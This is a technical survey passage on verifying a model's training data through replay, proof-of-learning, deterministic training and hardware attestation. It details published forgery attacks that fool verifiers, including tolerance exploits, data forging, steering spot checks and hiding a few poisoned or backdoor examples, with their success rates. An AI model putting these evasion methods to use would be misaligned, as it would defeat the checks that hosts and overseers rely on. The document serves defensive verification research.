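| Other data would produce different weights | Mostly right | Mostly right, and the host's main defense |

Fang and colleagues tested whether a new training run could end at a stolen model's weights. They trained ResNet-20 repeatedly with the same data and settings, changing only the starting weights and the batch order. The final weights were 71 units apart on average, but only about 55 units from zero. They also searched the whole dataset for a training image that would move a new network closer to the stolen weights, and found none. This helps the owner of a stolen model but not a host, because the uploader already has the original starting weights and every step after them.

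The host has to rely on the replay. If training on the listed batches reproduces the recorded weights, the uploader either used those batches or found a way to make other training look the same.

### Forgeries that fit inside the tolerance

Zhang, Liu and colleagues (2021) reported the first successful forgeries in *"Adversarial Examples" for Proof-of-Learning*. Adversarial examples are images changed too slightly for people to notice but enough to make a classifier give a wrong answer. Zhang and colleagues used similar changes to control what a network learned from an image. They first tried to make a single training step carry a partly trained network to the stolen weights. This failed. On CIFAR-10, the replay error was 0.28 times the distance between two unrelated networks, compared with 0.03 times for an honest record.

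Their successful forgeries used the tolerance δ instead. If the checkpoints in a forged record are already closer together than δ, the replay only has to stay near its starting point, so the forger needs images that teach the network almost nothing. Zhang and colleagues counted a forgery as successful if its replay errors were smaller than those of an honest record and it took less time and storage to make. Their most efficient version worked on three networks:

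| Network and data | Steps in a successful forgery | Steps in honest training |
|---|---|---|
| ResNet-20, CIFAR-10 | 1,000 to 6,000 | 78,000 |
| ResNet-50, CIFAR-100 | 1,500 to 4,000 | 78,000 |
| ResNet-18, ten classes of ImageNet | 500 to 18,000 | 20,200 |

A forgery with too few steps fails because its checkpoints are too far apart. Adding too many steps makes forging slower than training, since each forged step takes more computation than an honest one. An uploader could ignore the upper limits on the number of steps.

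However, these forgeries depend on altered images. Zhang and colleagues acknowledge that a verifier who knows the dataset in advance could easily stop them by checking its integrity, which a host can do with the Merkle root it signed. But the altered images look the same as the originals, so an uploader who prepared them before the screen could probably get them approved. Text is harder to alter this way because any change to a word is visible.

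Fang and colleagues, several of whom had helped design the original scheme, disputed the results. On CIFAR-100, they could not get the forgery to work when they shortened the checkpoint interval from 100 steps to 10, and they argued that the verifier, not the trainer, should choose the interval. In a blog post, *Are adversarial examples against proof-of-learning adversarial?*, Fang, Jia and colleagues noted that even the errors Zhang and colleagues reported when replaying honest training were about ten times smaller than in the original experiments, which suggests that Zhang and colleagues trained and verified on the same machine.

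The complaint about the interval is only partly fair. Jia and colleagues had suggested saving a checkpoint once per epoch, or every 390 steps, so an interval of 100 steps was stricter than their suggestion.

Fang and colleagues agreed that the check was insecure and found a forgery that takes less than a fortieth of the computation. Their forgery also relies on steps smaller than the tolerance, but the forger gets them by declaring settings under which training hardly moves the weights, whatever the images are. On ResNet-20 and ResNet-50, the replay errors stayed far below a threshold of 0.008 even when the verifier replayed every update. For each checkpoint interval, the forgery takes about as much computation as running one batch through the network once. Honest training takes about 300 times as much for an interval of 100 steps.

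This forgery is more dangerous to a host because committing to the dataset doesn't prevent it. An uploader could list all 51,200 screened examples and give a valid root for them, even though the adapter was trained on other data.

The weakness lies in using the same δ for every step. Fang and colleagues propose a threshold that shrinks with the update:

δ = α × min(‖g‖, ‖g′‖)

Here g is the recorded change in the weights over a stretch of training, g′ is the change the verifier gets by replaying that stretch, and the bars stand for length. With α = 1, this threshold rejected both their own forgery and the one by Zhang and colleagues. It still accepted all five honest training runs they tried with a learning rate 100 times lower than usual.

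α = 1 is far too loose for checking an uploader, because g and g′ can point almost 60 degrees apart and still pass. In the earlier example, two undeclared steps were hidden among ten declared ones. If all twelve steps are about the same size and point in unrelated directions, the undeclared pair shifts the weights by about 1.4 step lengths and the declared ten by about 3.2, so the error is less than half of what the threshold allows. A host would need a much smaller α, set just above the rounding error it measures in honest runs.

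### Forgeries that steer the check

Jia and colleagues had acknowledged that checking only the largest updates was a weakness, and Fang and colleagues also tested it. They built records with five large, genuine updates in each epoch and false ones everywhere else. A verifier that replayed the five largest updates in each epoch checked only genuine ones and missed the forgery, though replaying a sixth would have exposed it.

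Picking stretches to replay at random, after the uploader has submitted the record, works well against thieves, who have to forge most of a run. If 60 of the 80 stretches in the example record were false, a host that replayed five would have a more than 99.9% chance of finding at least one. But an uploader may need only one false stretch, and the host would then have a 6% chance of finding it. For a 95% chance, it would have to replay 76 of the 80.

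A better rule would pick a small set of steps that is sure to include a false one whenever the record contains any. Fang and colleagues call this a representative subset. Update size can't identify such a subset because it describes each step in isolation, and a representative step would have to provide information about the others. Nobody knows how to find a representative subset, or whether a typical record has one smaller than the record itself.

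### Why nobody can prove the check secure

The representative subset is one of three open problems that led Fang and colleagues to conclude that nobody can yet prove proof-of-learning secure. Another is how to find the lowest threshold for each step that accepts enough honest updates. They prove that there is also a highest threshold that keeps the share of accepted forgeries below a chosen limit. If the highest is below the lowest, no threshold can do both. To calculate either, the verifier would need to know how rounding errors behave throughout training on the trainer's hardware and software. The highest also depends on what forgers are likely to submit.

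It remains unknown whether knowing a model's final weights makes it easier to construct a valid training record that leads to them. Training can produce many different sets of weights, and many paths may lead to each set. Fang and colleagues tried to reach known weights by reordering the data, inventing new data, and changing the optimizer. None of these methods worked with less computation than training, but a future method might.

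That last problem doesn't matter for a host, since the uploader already has a valid path, but the other two remain. The host can replay the whole run so that it doesn't need a representative subset, but it then loses the savings that made replay attractive. It can shrink the tolerance by using the same hardware and software as the uploader.

### Changing the data and keeping the weights

Data forging is the method closest to what an uploader needs. The forger keeps the genuine checkpoints but replaces a batch in the record with another that would have produced nearly the same update. This is possible because only the batch's average gradient affects the update, and different batches can have almost the same average, just as different groups of people can have the same average height.

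Thudi and colleagues prove that larger batches make forging easier. For a batch of b examples, the chance that its average update lies more than ε from the expected one is at most σ²/(bε²), where σ² measures how much the updates from single examples vary. As b grows, batches produce nearly the same update, so a forger can substitute one for another. But the proof assumes that the original and replacement examples come from the same source. An uploader who wants to replace harmful examples with harmless ones draws from two different sources, whose average updates may differ however large the batches are.

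Thudi and colleagues tried the method on LeNet5, a small classifier of handwritten digits. They replaced batches that contained a particular image with batches that did not. With 1,000 images per batch, the forged updates produced weights that differed from the recorded ones by about 10⁻⁶. When they could draw on only 1,000 images in total, the error stayed below 10⁻⁴. They presented these as early results and did not test whether errors of that size could be mistaken for rounding noise. Kong and colleagues used a faster version of the same method when they found that they could remove almost any training image from a log.

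Suliman, Halimi and colleagues (2024) tested this in *Towards a Re-evaluation of Data Forging Attacks in Practice*. They first measured honest replay errors on four small models, including a language model with 658,000 weights that judged film reviews. In ordinary 32-bit arithmetic, the largest honest error was about 10⁻⁶. They then ran the published forging methods on the same training records:

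| What the forger replaced | Number format | Error compared with the largest honest error |
|---|---|---|
| Whole batch | 32-bit or float16 | At least 10,000 times larger |
| Whole batch | bfloat16 | About 100 times larger |
| One example | 32-bit or float16 | From 10 to almost 100,000 times larger |
| One example in 100 | bfloat16 | At best, about the same size |

Suliman and colleagues conclude that existing forging methods can't fool a verifier who has carefully measured honest errors. The last row is the concern for a host, because language models often train in bfloat16, a 16-bit format that rounds coarsely, and an uploader might need to hide only one example per batch.

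An example is also easier to hide if the model already predicts it well. Its gradient is then small, so replacing it with another easy example hardly changes the average gradient. An example the model predicts badly has a large gradient, which is hard to match with the forging methods. This helps the host, because examples that teach a model something new start out hard to predict. In a run of one epoch, each appears only once, and over several epochs the forger would have to hide every appearance, including the early ones. The host has less protection against examples that strengthen something the base model already tends to do, since these may be easy to predict from the start.

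The verifier still has to choose a threshold. With LeNet, the error from honestly repeating a step was about 10⁻⁸ on the same graphics processor and 10⁻⁷ on a different model of processor. Deterministic mode reduced the error to zero on the same processor but raised it to 10⁻⁶ between the two. A host that tested only its own hardware could therefore set the threshold too low and reject honest uploaders. To allow for unknown hardware, it might have to raise the threshold a hundredfold, which is about the size of the gap that exposes whole-batch forgeries in bfloat16.

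Baluta and colleagues would accept no error. They proved that existing forging methods can't reproduce an update exactly, but their rule requires the verifier to have the original hardware and software. Suliman and colleagues, who extend their analysis, consider that unrealistic as a general requirement. They also note that proving what a model learned from requires replaying every step.

### Could someone forge an update exactly?

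A forged batch with exactly the same gradient as the original would pass at any threshold that accepts honest trainers. Suliman and colleagues prove that no such forgery exists for batches of one example in fully connected networks, where every unit in a layer feeds every unit in the next. With larger batches, there can be infinitely many exact matches. They constructed some with an error of only about 10⁻⁷, but the images contained impossible pixel values, so a verifier could reject them immediately. They suspect that finding valid images with matching gradients is computationally infeasible even for very simple models.

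Dixit, Hui and Saab (2025) approach the question from the other side in *The Measure of Deception*, asking how much of the space of possible data would work as a forgery. For examples described by d numbers, they show that the share whose gradient lies within ε of a target shrinks at least as fast as

ε^((d − r)/2)

where r is a number smaller than d that depends on the model. If d − r is 20, a tolerance ten times tighter shrinks this bound ten billion times. The result doesn't contradict the proof by Thudi and colleagues, who held the tolerance fixed and let the batches grow. Dixit and colleagues let the tolerance shrink.

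They conclude that a forger would have to use very unusual data, which statistical tests could pick out. But a determined uploader would search for a match instead of drawing examples at random, so forgery could succeed even if matches are rare. They also show that, for some well-behaved models, replacement data very different from the original can leave the final weights almost unchanged. Their analysis treats data as points in a continuous space, so it applies only loosely to text.

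A host can make the search much harder than in these studies. Every screened example has to appear in the example record exactly once, so an uploader who trained on 100 undeclared examples in place of 100 screened ones would have to fit those screened examples back into the forged record. The uploader can't bring in better replacements from outside, but could still rearrange the batches to find a closer match. If the host sets the order with a random seed that it issues after the screen, every batch in the record is fixed in advance, and the forgery works only if those batches happen to produce the recorded updates.

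### A formal criterion for honest records

By 2025, researchers had broken several schemes that had first looked secure. Chang, Jiang and colleagues (2025) tried to find out what separates honest records from forged ones in general, in *Towards Understanding and Enhancing Security of Proof-of-Training for DNN Model Ownership Verification*. Their main theorem uses mutual information, a measure of how much one thing reveals about another:

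I(D; T) > I(D′; T′)

In an honest record, the data D determine where the weights go and so leave a trace in the checkpoints T. A forger steers the weights toward values chosen beforehand, so the forged data D′ leave less of a trace in the forged checkpoints T′.

Chang and colleagues turn this into a test that doesn't use the original data. The verifier creates artificial images that would produce roughly the recorded checkpoints if the declared training program were run on them. It then trains new networks on those images and measures the networks' accuracy. If the record is genuine, the artificial images should resemble the original training images closely enough to be useful for training.

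One experiment compared honest records with seven forged ones, using three networks on both CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100. With the largest sets of artificial images, 500 or 1,000, the honest record's accuracy was 7% to 41% higher than the best forgery's in all six cases. Smaller sets gave unreliable results. In one case with 100 images, the honest record scored about half as high as the best forgery.

The theorem assumes that forging takes fewer resources than honest training. Chang and colleagues exclude forgers who would use more, because someone with unlimited resources could try every possible record until one passed. That is reasonable in an ownership dispute, but it excludes the uploader. Their test also picks the most convincing of several competing records, while a host receives only one and has no passing score to compare it with. 100 undeclared examples among 51,200 would probably have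 little effect on the accuracy of the new networks, so a record that omitted them could score as well as an honest one.

Some of this is easy to repair. Chang and colleagues worry that a forger could hide the steering inside the training program, which the verifier receives as finished software. A host can require a standard program and run its own copy. The host has also seen the declared data, so it can replay the actual batches instead of reconstructing them. The assumption about how much computation forging takes is harder to replace. The host needs a guarantee that holds even if the uploader spends far more computation on forging than on training, as long as a successful forgery would take more than the uploader can obtain. Cryptographers design their proofs to meet that standard, and Fang and colleagues suggest combining cryptographic methods with replay.

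## Later replay schemes: fixed randomness, memorization tests and weight sketches

A host can make forgery harder, even though replay doesn't meet cryptographic standards. The known forgeries rely on the forger's freedom to choose the data, on the tolerance for rounding errors, or on parts of the training run that the verifier never replays. Researchers have since found partial remedies for each.

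### Deriving the data order from the dataset

In *Tools for Verifying Neural Models' Training Data* (2023), Choi, Shavit and Duvenaud set out to verify which data produced a model, a goal close to what a host needs. They wanted to stop any forger with realistic computing power, even one who uses more compute on the forgery than honest training would require.

In their scheme, the dataset determines the random seed:

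seed = H(H(d₁), H(d₂), …, H(dₙ), s)

Here H is a hash function, d₁ to dₙ are the examples, and s is a 32-bit number that the trainer picks. Changing s lets the trainer repeat a run with a different seed. A public algorithm turns the seed into the starting weights and the order of the examples. The last examples in that order stay out of training, and the verifier later uses them as text the model has never seen.

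If an uploader replaces a single harmful example in the record with a harmless one, the seed changes. This reorders the entire dataset, so the checkpoints from the real run no longer match the record. The scheme also makes it hard to design examples that push the weights in a chosen direction, because the forger has to finalize the examples before knowing what the weights will be when the model trains on them.

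The uploader can still choose from about four billion orders by varying s, unless the host picks s after the screen. The rule for starting weights is less useful to a host, because it already has to check the base model's digest and the adapter's starting values.

### Testing for recent memorization

The host still has to check that the checkpoints came from training in the required order. Choi and colleagues found a way to do this without replaying every stretch. A model predicts the examples it has just trained on unusually well, and this advantage fades as training continues. They measure it as

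M(d, W) = average loss on unseen examples − loss on d

where the loss is a measure of how badly a model with weights W predicts a text. For an example from the 30th stretch of a run, M should rise sharply between checkpoints 29 and 30.

To test the order, the verifier finds the median rise among examples from the whole dataset, then samples examples from the stretch in question. If the order is false, about half of the sample should lie above the median, and the chance that 70 or more out of 100 would is about 1 in 25,000.

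A similar test limits how many declared examples the trainer could have skipped. The verifier finds a threshold such that M's rise is below it for 10% of unseen examples. Skipped examples would behave like unseen ones, so about 10% of them would also fall below the threshold. If 2% of all declared examples fall below it, the trainer skipped at most about 20% of them.

The combined protocol works like this:

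1. Check that the record ends in the submitted weights.
2. Hash the dataset to get the seed, and check that the starting weights and the data order follow from it.
3. In every stretch, calculate the loss on about 1% of the examples. Flag the stretch if the order looks wrong, if too many examples may be missing, if the loss on unseen text jumps, or if the weights moved unusually far.
4. Replay the flagged stretches and a few random ones, and treat a result outside the tolerance as strong evidence of forgery.

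The memorization tests add about 1.3% to the compute used for training. They sample 1% of the examples and calculate the loss four times for each one. Each calculation takes about a third as much compute as training on the example once, so the total is 4 × 1% × 1/3. The replays in the last step take additional compute.

Choi and colleagues trained GPT-2, a language model with 124 million weights, for 18,000 steps and saved a checkpoint every 1,000 steps. They also examined published checkpoints of three Pythia models, with 70 million to 1 billion weights. The effect appeared in all of them and was clearest in the largest. They also used it to detect a record in which they had filled the gap between two checkpoints with artificial checkpoints.

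However, the effect weakened toward the end of training, when the learning rate was low, and the test for skipped examples didn't work well on the smallest model. The experiments did not include adapters. Membership tests detect far fewer of the training examples for adapters than for fully fine-tuned models, so this effect may also be weaker in adapters.

### Why added data escapes

An uploader who trains on 100 extra examples can easily pass these tests, because the run did use all the declared examples in the right order. As with membership tests, the host can't check examples it doesn't have. When Choi and colleagues added 50% more data to one stretch of the GPT-2 run, the memorization test showed no difference.

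The extra data did leave other traces. The weights moved farther in that stretch, and replaying the stretch without the extra data produced different weights. Both traces also appeared when the extra data made up only 5% of the stretch and came from a different source, code from GitHub. But each stretch contained about 490 million tokens, so 5% was about 25 million, and an uploader may need to add only a few thousand.

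The uploader could also drop some declared examples to keep the weights from moving too far. The test for skipped examples is meant to catch this, but Choi and colleagues only tried to detect omissions of at least 5% of a stretch. An uploader who dropped 100 of the 51,200 examples, spread over the whole run, would leave out only 0.2%.

Choi and colleagues acknowledge that their defenses would miss a modest amount of data added in a few stretches of training, and that they can't yet detect a backdoor, a hidden behavior that a particular input triggers. A host has most reason to fear this kind of cheating. To catch it, the host has to replay the right steps and be able to trust small differences in the result.

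### Making a rerun match exactly

If an honest rerun gave exactly the same weights, the host could set the tolerance to zero. Srivastava, Arora and Boneh (2024) reproduced weights exactly across different graphics processors in *Optimistic Verifiable Training by Controlling Hardware Nondeterminism*. Their scheme is meant for a client who hires a company to train a model and later asks an auditor to repeat the training.

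Both the trainer and the auditor calculate with more digits than the model needs, then round after every layer. Differences between chips usually affect only the last digits, so rounding usually removes them. If one chip gets 0.12301 and the other 0.12303, both round to 0.12. But if they get 0.12499 and 0.12501, one rounds to 0.12 and the other to 0.13, and the two runs diverge.

To prevent this, the trainer logs "up" or "down" when a value lies close enough to a rounding boundary that another chip might round it differently, and the auditor rounds in the logged direction. For all other values, the trainer logs "ignore".

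Srivastava and colleagues trained an image classifier with 23 million weights and fine-tuned GPT-2 on Shakespeare. The weights matched exactly for every pairing of three NVIDIA processors. The method took the trainer 1.2 to 1.4 times as long as ordinary training, and the auditor 1.3 to 1.7 times as long.

Both sides also hash their checkpoints into a Merkle tree. If the roots match, the audit ends. If they differ, the two sides compare hashes down the tree to find the first checkpoint where they disagree, which takes about ten comparisons for 800 checkpoints. An honest uploader could use the same procedure to contest a rejection, since a third party would have to rerun only the disputed step.

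When the auditor reruns the whole job, the trainer can save a 32-byte digest for each checkpoint instead of the intermediate weights. The rounding log is much larger. For GPT-2, it took up about 20 megabytes per step with only 512 tokens per batch, although the auditor needed only about 20 of the entries. The log's size depends on the outputs of all the layers, including frozen ones, so training only an adapter doesn't make it much smaller. By a rough estimate, an 8-billion-parameter Llama model would produce about 20 gigabytes of log per step with batches of 64 examples of 500 tokens each.

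The log could also give a dishonest trainer some influence over the result, because a trainer who knows the auditor's hardware could choose the rounding directions that lead to the most useful model. Srivastava and colleagues argue that nobody could plant a chosen backdoor this way, because every candidate model still comes from the approved data and settings. In their tests, differences between processors moved the final weights by 1.1 units, whereas changing the data order moved them by 133. They leave open what a careful choice of roundings could achieve.

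Newer methods do without the log:

- *Hawkeye* (2026) describes software that reproduces an NVIDIA chip's matrix multiplications exactly on an ordinary processor. The trainer doesn't have to change anything, but the verifier has to know which chip the trainer used.
- The training software for *OPEN-1B*, a model with 1.6 billion weights, adds numbers in the same order on every chip. Anyone can repeat any step exactly on an ordinary processor, an NVIDIA card or an Apple computer. Training took about five times as long as with optimized software on the project's six-machine cluster, and would have taken about seven times as long on one machine.
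- *CertiSum* (2026) describes training with 4-bit numbers that gives identical results on AMD and NVIDIA chips. It is often faster than ordinary 16-bit training.

Large developers have their own reasons for making training repeatable, such as finding bugs. According to *Taming Bitwise Behavior in GPU Kernels with Tensor Core* (2026), DeepSeek made the training software for its V4 model deterministic from end to end. A host could require uploaders to use such software, and then wouldn't have to allow for unknown hardware.

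An exact match rules out every forgery that relies on the tolerance, including the known ways of replacing a batch in the record, but only in the steps that the host replays.

### Replaying steps during training

*Training Witnesses* (Liu and Sharma, 2026) has the replay run on the trainer's own machine during training. The replay then uses the same hardware as the original step, and the trainer doesn't have to save thousands of checkpoints. Liu and Sharma developed the method for researchers who want to prove how they trained their models, but it would suit an uploader too.

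At every step, their software does the following:

1. It records a hash of the batch and short fingerprints of the weights and the optimizer's state.
2. It runs the training step and records fingerprints of the result.
3. It hashes these records together with secret values, and the outcome decides whether to replay the step. In most of the tests it replayed 1% of steps.
4. If it replays the step, it runs the declared update again from the same starting point and compares the results.
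5. It signs the record, which includes a hash of the previous record, and then discards the signing key and derives a new one.

The trainer can't predict which steps the software will replay, because the choice depends on results already recorded. The signed chain prevents anyone from editing or removing a step later.

The fingerprint of the weights, which Liu and Sharma call a sketch, is a set of weighted sums that the software then hashes. Suppose a row contains two weights, 3 and 5, and the sketch is 0.6 times the first plus 0.8 times the second, or 5.8. Changing the 3 to a 4 raises the sketch to 6.4. To hide the change, a forger would also have to lower the 5 to 4.25. With l sums per row, a forger has to change at least l + 1 weights in that row to keep all the sums the same. The sums are quick enough to compute after every step, and the host can recompute them from the uploaded weights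 to check that those weights belong to the recorded run.

The sketch after each step also has to match the sketch before the next one. If an uploader stopped between steps 700 and 701 to train on something else, the two sketches would almost certainly differ, and the record would fail the check without any replay. To avoid this, the uploader would have to include the undeclared examples in a recorded step, where only a replay can expose them.

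The records contain hashes of short passages from each batch, so a host could compare the whole run with the dataset it screened. The software also measures the size of the program that performs each update, because an uploader could otherwise hide training examples in the code.

Liu and Sharma tested the method on language models with 100 million to 2 billion weights. Training the largest, which they split across two processors, took at most 1.19 times as long and used at most 1.11 times as much memory. With 1% of updates replayed, the software detected added, removed and replaced data almost every time, in amounts that earlier studies had found sufficient to poison a model. In the same comparison, the memorization test by Choi and colleagues was unreliable at detecting added data.

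They also tried to defeat the sketch by adjusting a finished model to change its output on chosen texts while keeping the sums the same. They couldn't change that output much without also spoiling the model's output on ordinary training text, and the sketch still detected the attempts they report.

The formal guarantee is much weaker than these results. A replay compares the sketch, the optimizer's state and one randomly chosen weight. If a forger found a change that left the sketch and the optimizer's state intact, only the single weight could reveal it. With 100 sums per row, such a change might affect just 101 of 2 billion weights, and a replay would have about a 1 in 20 million chance of picking one of them. Ordinary training on undeclared examples changes far more weights, so a replay should detect it.

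### A checker on the uploader's machine

All of this depends on the attestor, a program that runs on a computer the uploader controls and that chooses the steps, compares the results and signs the records. In their proofs, Liu and Sharma assume a cryptographic proof shows that the attestor ran correctly. To make the software fast enough, they replaced that proof with obfuscation, which scrambles the program and its keys to make them hard to read or alter. They then assume that the trainer can't imitate the attestor, extract its code, or modify it without spoiling the record.

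This is a strong assumption, because the uploader can study the program for as long as they like. Anyone who extracted the main signing key could sign a record of a run that never took place, and the record would pass the host's checks. The key might also spread to other uploaders, who could use it until the developers replaced it.

Part of the checking code also runs in the same Python process as the uploader's training script, so the script could try to alter that code. Before using its own functions, the software compares them with saved fingerprints, and it refuses some risky operations. Liu and Sharma describe this protection as best-effort.

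Their evidence that the obfuscation works is limited. They gave the software to an AI agent running Kimi K3 and asked it to produce a valid record for a model with undeclared training data, which the agent had not managed after eight hours. They did not commission a professional security audit, and they don't claim the protection is complete. Until someone tests it much harder, a host should treat these records as a deterrent to casual cheating. Running the attestor in a trusted execution environment would replace the obfuscation with hardware protection.

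The method also doesn't verify the starting weights in fine-tuning. Liu and Sharma assume that the verifier can inspect them, so the host has to check them separately.

### How many steps a spot check has to cover

Suppose the checker can't be fooled and always detects a false step when it replays one. Let p be the chance that it replays any given step, and k the number of false steps, in which the uploader trained on something other than the recorded batch. The checker misses all of them with probability (1 − p)^k, so the chance of catching the uploader is

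1 − (1 − p)^k

If 10 of the 800 steps in the example are false and the checker replays 1% of steps, the chance is 1 − 0.99¹⁰, or 9.6%. The uploader gets away with it nine times out of ten. To catch this uploader 99% of the time, the checker would have to replay about 37% of the run:

| False steps | Chance of detection when replaying 1% | Share to replay for 99% detection | Steps out of 800 |
|---|---|---|---|
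| 1 | 1% | 99% | 792 |
| 2 | 2% | 90% | 720 |
| 10 | 9.6% | 37% | 295 |
| 100 | 63% | 4.5% | 36 |
| 459 | 99% | 1% | 8 |

The second row may be the most realistic for a careful uploader, because 100 undeclared examples fit into two batches of 64. Liu and Sharma achieved near-certain detection in tests that spread the undeclared data evenly over the run, which made many steps false. An uploader would instead concentrate the data in a few steps.

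The figures also assume that the checker picks single steps. If it instead replayed 37% of the 10-step stretches, an uploader who put all 10 false steps into one stretch would have only a 37% chance of being caught. To let the host pick single steps after the run, the uploader would have to save a checkpoint at every step, which would take about 400 gigabytes for the example adapter. *Training Witnesses* avoids this by replaying a step while the necessary data are still in memory.

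Spot checks work better in pretraining, the long first phase in which a model learns from a huge collection of text. If the checker replays 1% of the steps, a run must contain 459 false steps for a 99% chance of detection. That is less than 0.5% of a pretraining run with 100,000 steps, but 57% of the example run. At this replay rate, the checker would almost certainly catch a developer who secretly used a large amount of forbidden data in pretraining.

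This advantage disappears if the forbidden data are few enough to fit into one or two pretraining batches, which can contain millions of tokens. *OPEN-1B* raises this objection to all probabilistic checks, because a few examples can be enough to plant a backdoor. It proposes having many volunteers replay single steps until they have covered the whole run. *What does it take to catch a Chinchilla?*, which laid the groundwork for the protocol by Choi and colleagues, limits its proposals to large training runs, though it acknowledges that people can do serious harm by fine-tuning existing models.

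Short runs also take little compute to repeat. Liu and Sharma suggest that, at a replay rate of 1%, a cheating trainer would need 100 full training runs on average to get one that passes, but this holds only if about 460 steps are false. With 10 false steps, the first attempt passes 90% of the time. Raising the replay rate to 37% would bring the average for 10 false steps to about 100 attempts, but an uploader might be willing to train a small adapter that many times.

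To defend against repeated attempts, the protocol has the verifier issue a random number for each run, accept only one attempt with it, and count an abandoned run as a failure. For this to work, the host has to limit how many numbers each verified customer gets, but also allow a few extra attempts for honest customers whose machines crash.

For a run of 800 steps, the host could rerun every step instead of a sample, using software that reproduces results exactly. It would then need only the screened data, the settings, the seed and the final weights, and a single false step would almost certainly produce a mismatch in the final weights. But the rerun would take at least as much compute as training the adapter.

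## Training inside attested hardware

A host doesn't have to rerun any of the training if it can trust a signed record from the machine that did it. The machine's processor can supply that record through remote attestation if the uploader trains in a trusted execution environment, which is isolated from the machine's owner. Chantasantitam and colleagues built PAL\*M, which applies remote attestation to language models. In one test, very close to the running example, they trained a LoRA adapter for an 8-billion-parameter Llama model on about 51,800 examples.

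PAL\*M builds on *Laminator* (2024), which used Intel's older SGX technology to attest the training of small classifiers. Laminator combines the signed measurements with the manufacturer's certificates in an "assertion bundle" that anyone can check. But all of its computation must run inside one SGX enclave, a protected area of memory on the main processor. This is a problem for language models, which need graphics processors and whose datasets may not fit in protected memory.

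### What the hardware measures and signs

PAL\*M runs in a confidential virtual machine, a complete operating system that the processor isolates from everything else on the server. Normally the hypervisor, the software that starts and manages virtual machines, can read and change their memory. Intel's TDX encrypts that memory and blocks the hypervisor's access to it. The graphics processor, an NVIDIA H100, also has a confidential mode. At startup, it agrees on keys with the virtual machine, and these keys are used to encrypt the traffic between them.

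A fine-tuning run then goes as follows:

1. TDX hashes the virtual machine's image, which contains the operating system and PAL\*M, and starts it.
2. The uploader asks for a fine-tuning run and supplies the base model, the dataset, the settings and a challenge, a value that shows the evidence is new.
3. PAL\*M loads the base model into protected memory and hashes it there, so any tampering on the disk beforehand will show.
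4. It trains the adapter and hashes the data as it reads them. It also collects a signed token that identifies the graphics processor's firmware and driver.
5. It hashes the finished adapter.
6. It passes all these measurements to the processor, which combines them with the image's hash in a report. A small Intel program checks that the report is authentic and signs it. The signed report is called a quote.

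The uploader sends the quote to the host along with the adapter. The host checks the signature and compares each measurement with a value it trusts:

| Measurement | What the host compares it with |
|---|---|
| TDX software | Intel's reference values |
| Graphics processor token | NVIDIA's reference values |
| Virtual machine image | An image that the host has approved |
| Base model and tokenizer | The publisher's digests |
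| Dataset | The hash of the screened dataset |
| Settings and any starting adapter | The uploader's declaration |
| Finished adapter | The uploaded file |
| Challenge | The value the host issued for this run |

If the uploader adds 100 examples to the 51,200, the dataset's hash changes and the host rejects the adapter. Unlike a spot check, attestation covers every training step and needs no tolerance for rounding errors. It also exposes earlier training hidden in the adapter's starting values, because the quote includes the hash of any adapter the run started from.

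The image is the weak point on the software side. Its hash identifies a program but doesn't show what the program does. If the image let the uploader log in or run a script that downloads more data, the quote would be genuine but provide almost no evidence of which data the weights were trained on. So the host should publish its own image, with a fixed training program, no remote login and no network access during training.

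Even then, the image's hash describes the software as it was at startup. PAL\*M runs on PyTorch and Hugging Face's libraries, which are large, and the uploader supplies the files they read. A file that exploits a bug in one of these libraries might change the program after the hash is taken. Chantasantitam and colleagues verified their protocol with Tamarin, a tool that searches for ways to break protocols, but they assumed that the software in the virtual machine is trustworthy.

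### Data on an untrusted disk

The simplest way to hash a dataset is to load it all into protected memory and hash it once. Training software often leaves the data on disk instead and fetches records as it needs them. The machine's owner controls that disk, so if the program hashes the whole file and then rereads the records during training, the owner can supply the screened file for the first reading and altered records for the second. Atlas, the framework from Intel Labs, hashes whole files, and Chantasantitam and colleagues point out that this makes it vulnerable to this switch.

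PAL\*M closes the gap by hashing each record at the moment the training program reads it. Its order-independent hash, called a multiset hash, turns each record into a large number and multiplies the numbers together:

MSH = h(r₁, 1) × h(r₂, 2) × … × h(rₙ, n) mod q

Here h is a hash function, r₁ to rₙ are the records, and "mod q" means keeping only the remainder after division by q, a 2,048-bit prime. Multiplication gives the same result in any order, so with q = 101 and three records that hash to 7, 20 and 33, the result is always 75. If the disk supplies an altered record that hashes to 34 instead of 33, the result is 13. With a prime as large as PAL\*M's, nobody can feasibly find a different set of records with the same product.

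The numbers 1 to n are the records' positions in the dataset. Without them, the owner could answer a request for record 5 with record 9 and a later request for record 9 with record 5. The product would stay the same, but the model would train in an order the owner picked.

The method requires the program to read every record exactly once, as the one-epoch run in the example does. By the formula, three full epochs should give the cube of the one-epoch value, so a host could probably extend the check to runs with several epochs. For programs that read only part of a dataset, Chantasantitam and colleagues suggest checking each record against a Merkle tree. The host in the example has already signed a Merkle root for the screened data, so this check would also work there.

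Otherwise the host needs to show that its Merkle root and the multiset hash came from the same dataset. PAL\*M can issue a separate attestation of this, which would take about three minutes for 51,200 records at its measured speed. A host that still has the data can skip the attestation and calculate the multiset hash itself.

### What the protection costs in time

Chantasantitam and colleagues timed the adapter training with and without PAL\*M's measurements:

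| Where the data were | Without measurements | With measurements | Increase |
|---|---|---|---|
| In protected memory | 268.30 minutes | 268.81 minutes | 0.2% |
| On disk | 258.07 minutes | 261.74 minutes | 1.4% |

With the data in memory, the extra half minute went almost entirely to hashing, and producing the attestations took about a second. With the data on disk, hashing a record took 2.4 milliseconds, compared with 311 milliseconds to train on it. The relative overhead is larger for faster operations. Preprocessing a dataset on disk, for example, took 60% longer with the measurements. But the fine-tuning dataset took up only 85 megabytes of memory, so an uploader has little reason to leave a dataset of this size on disk.

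Both columns come from a machine already in confidential mode, so they leave out the slowdown from the mode itself. For that, Chantasantitam and colleagues cite *Confidential LLM Inference* (2025), which found that TDX slowed language models by 5.5% to 10.7% compared with running directly on the hardware. Those models were answering prompts on ordinary processors, so the figures may not apply to training on a graphics processor.

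Asad and Grunseid (2026), in *Benchmarking Confidential Computing Performance on NVIDIA Blackwell GPUs*, ran the same jobs on one server with confidential mode on and off. With it on, the graphics processors calculated at almost full speed, and the delays came from encrypted communication with the main processor and with each other. Training a 41-billion-parameter model on eight graphics processors took 13% longer with confidential mode on in 16-bit arithmetic and 24% longer in 8-bit arithmetic. *The Serialized Bridge* (2026) reports similar results for a newer chip, the B300, which multiplied matrices at 99.8% of its normal speed.

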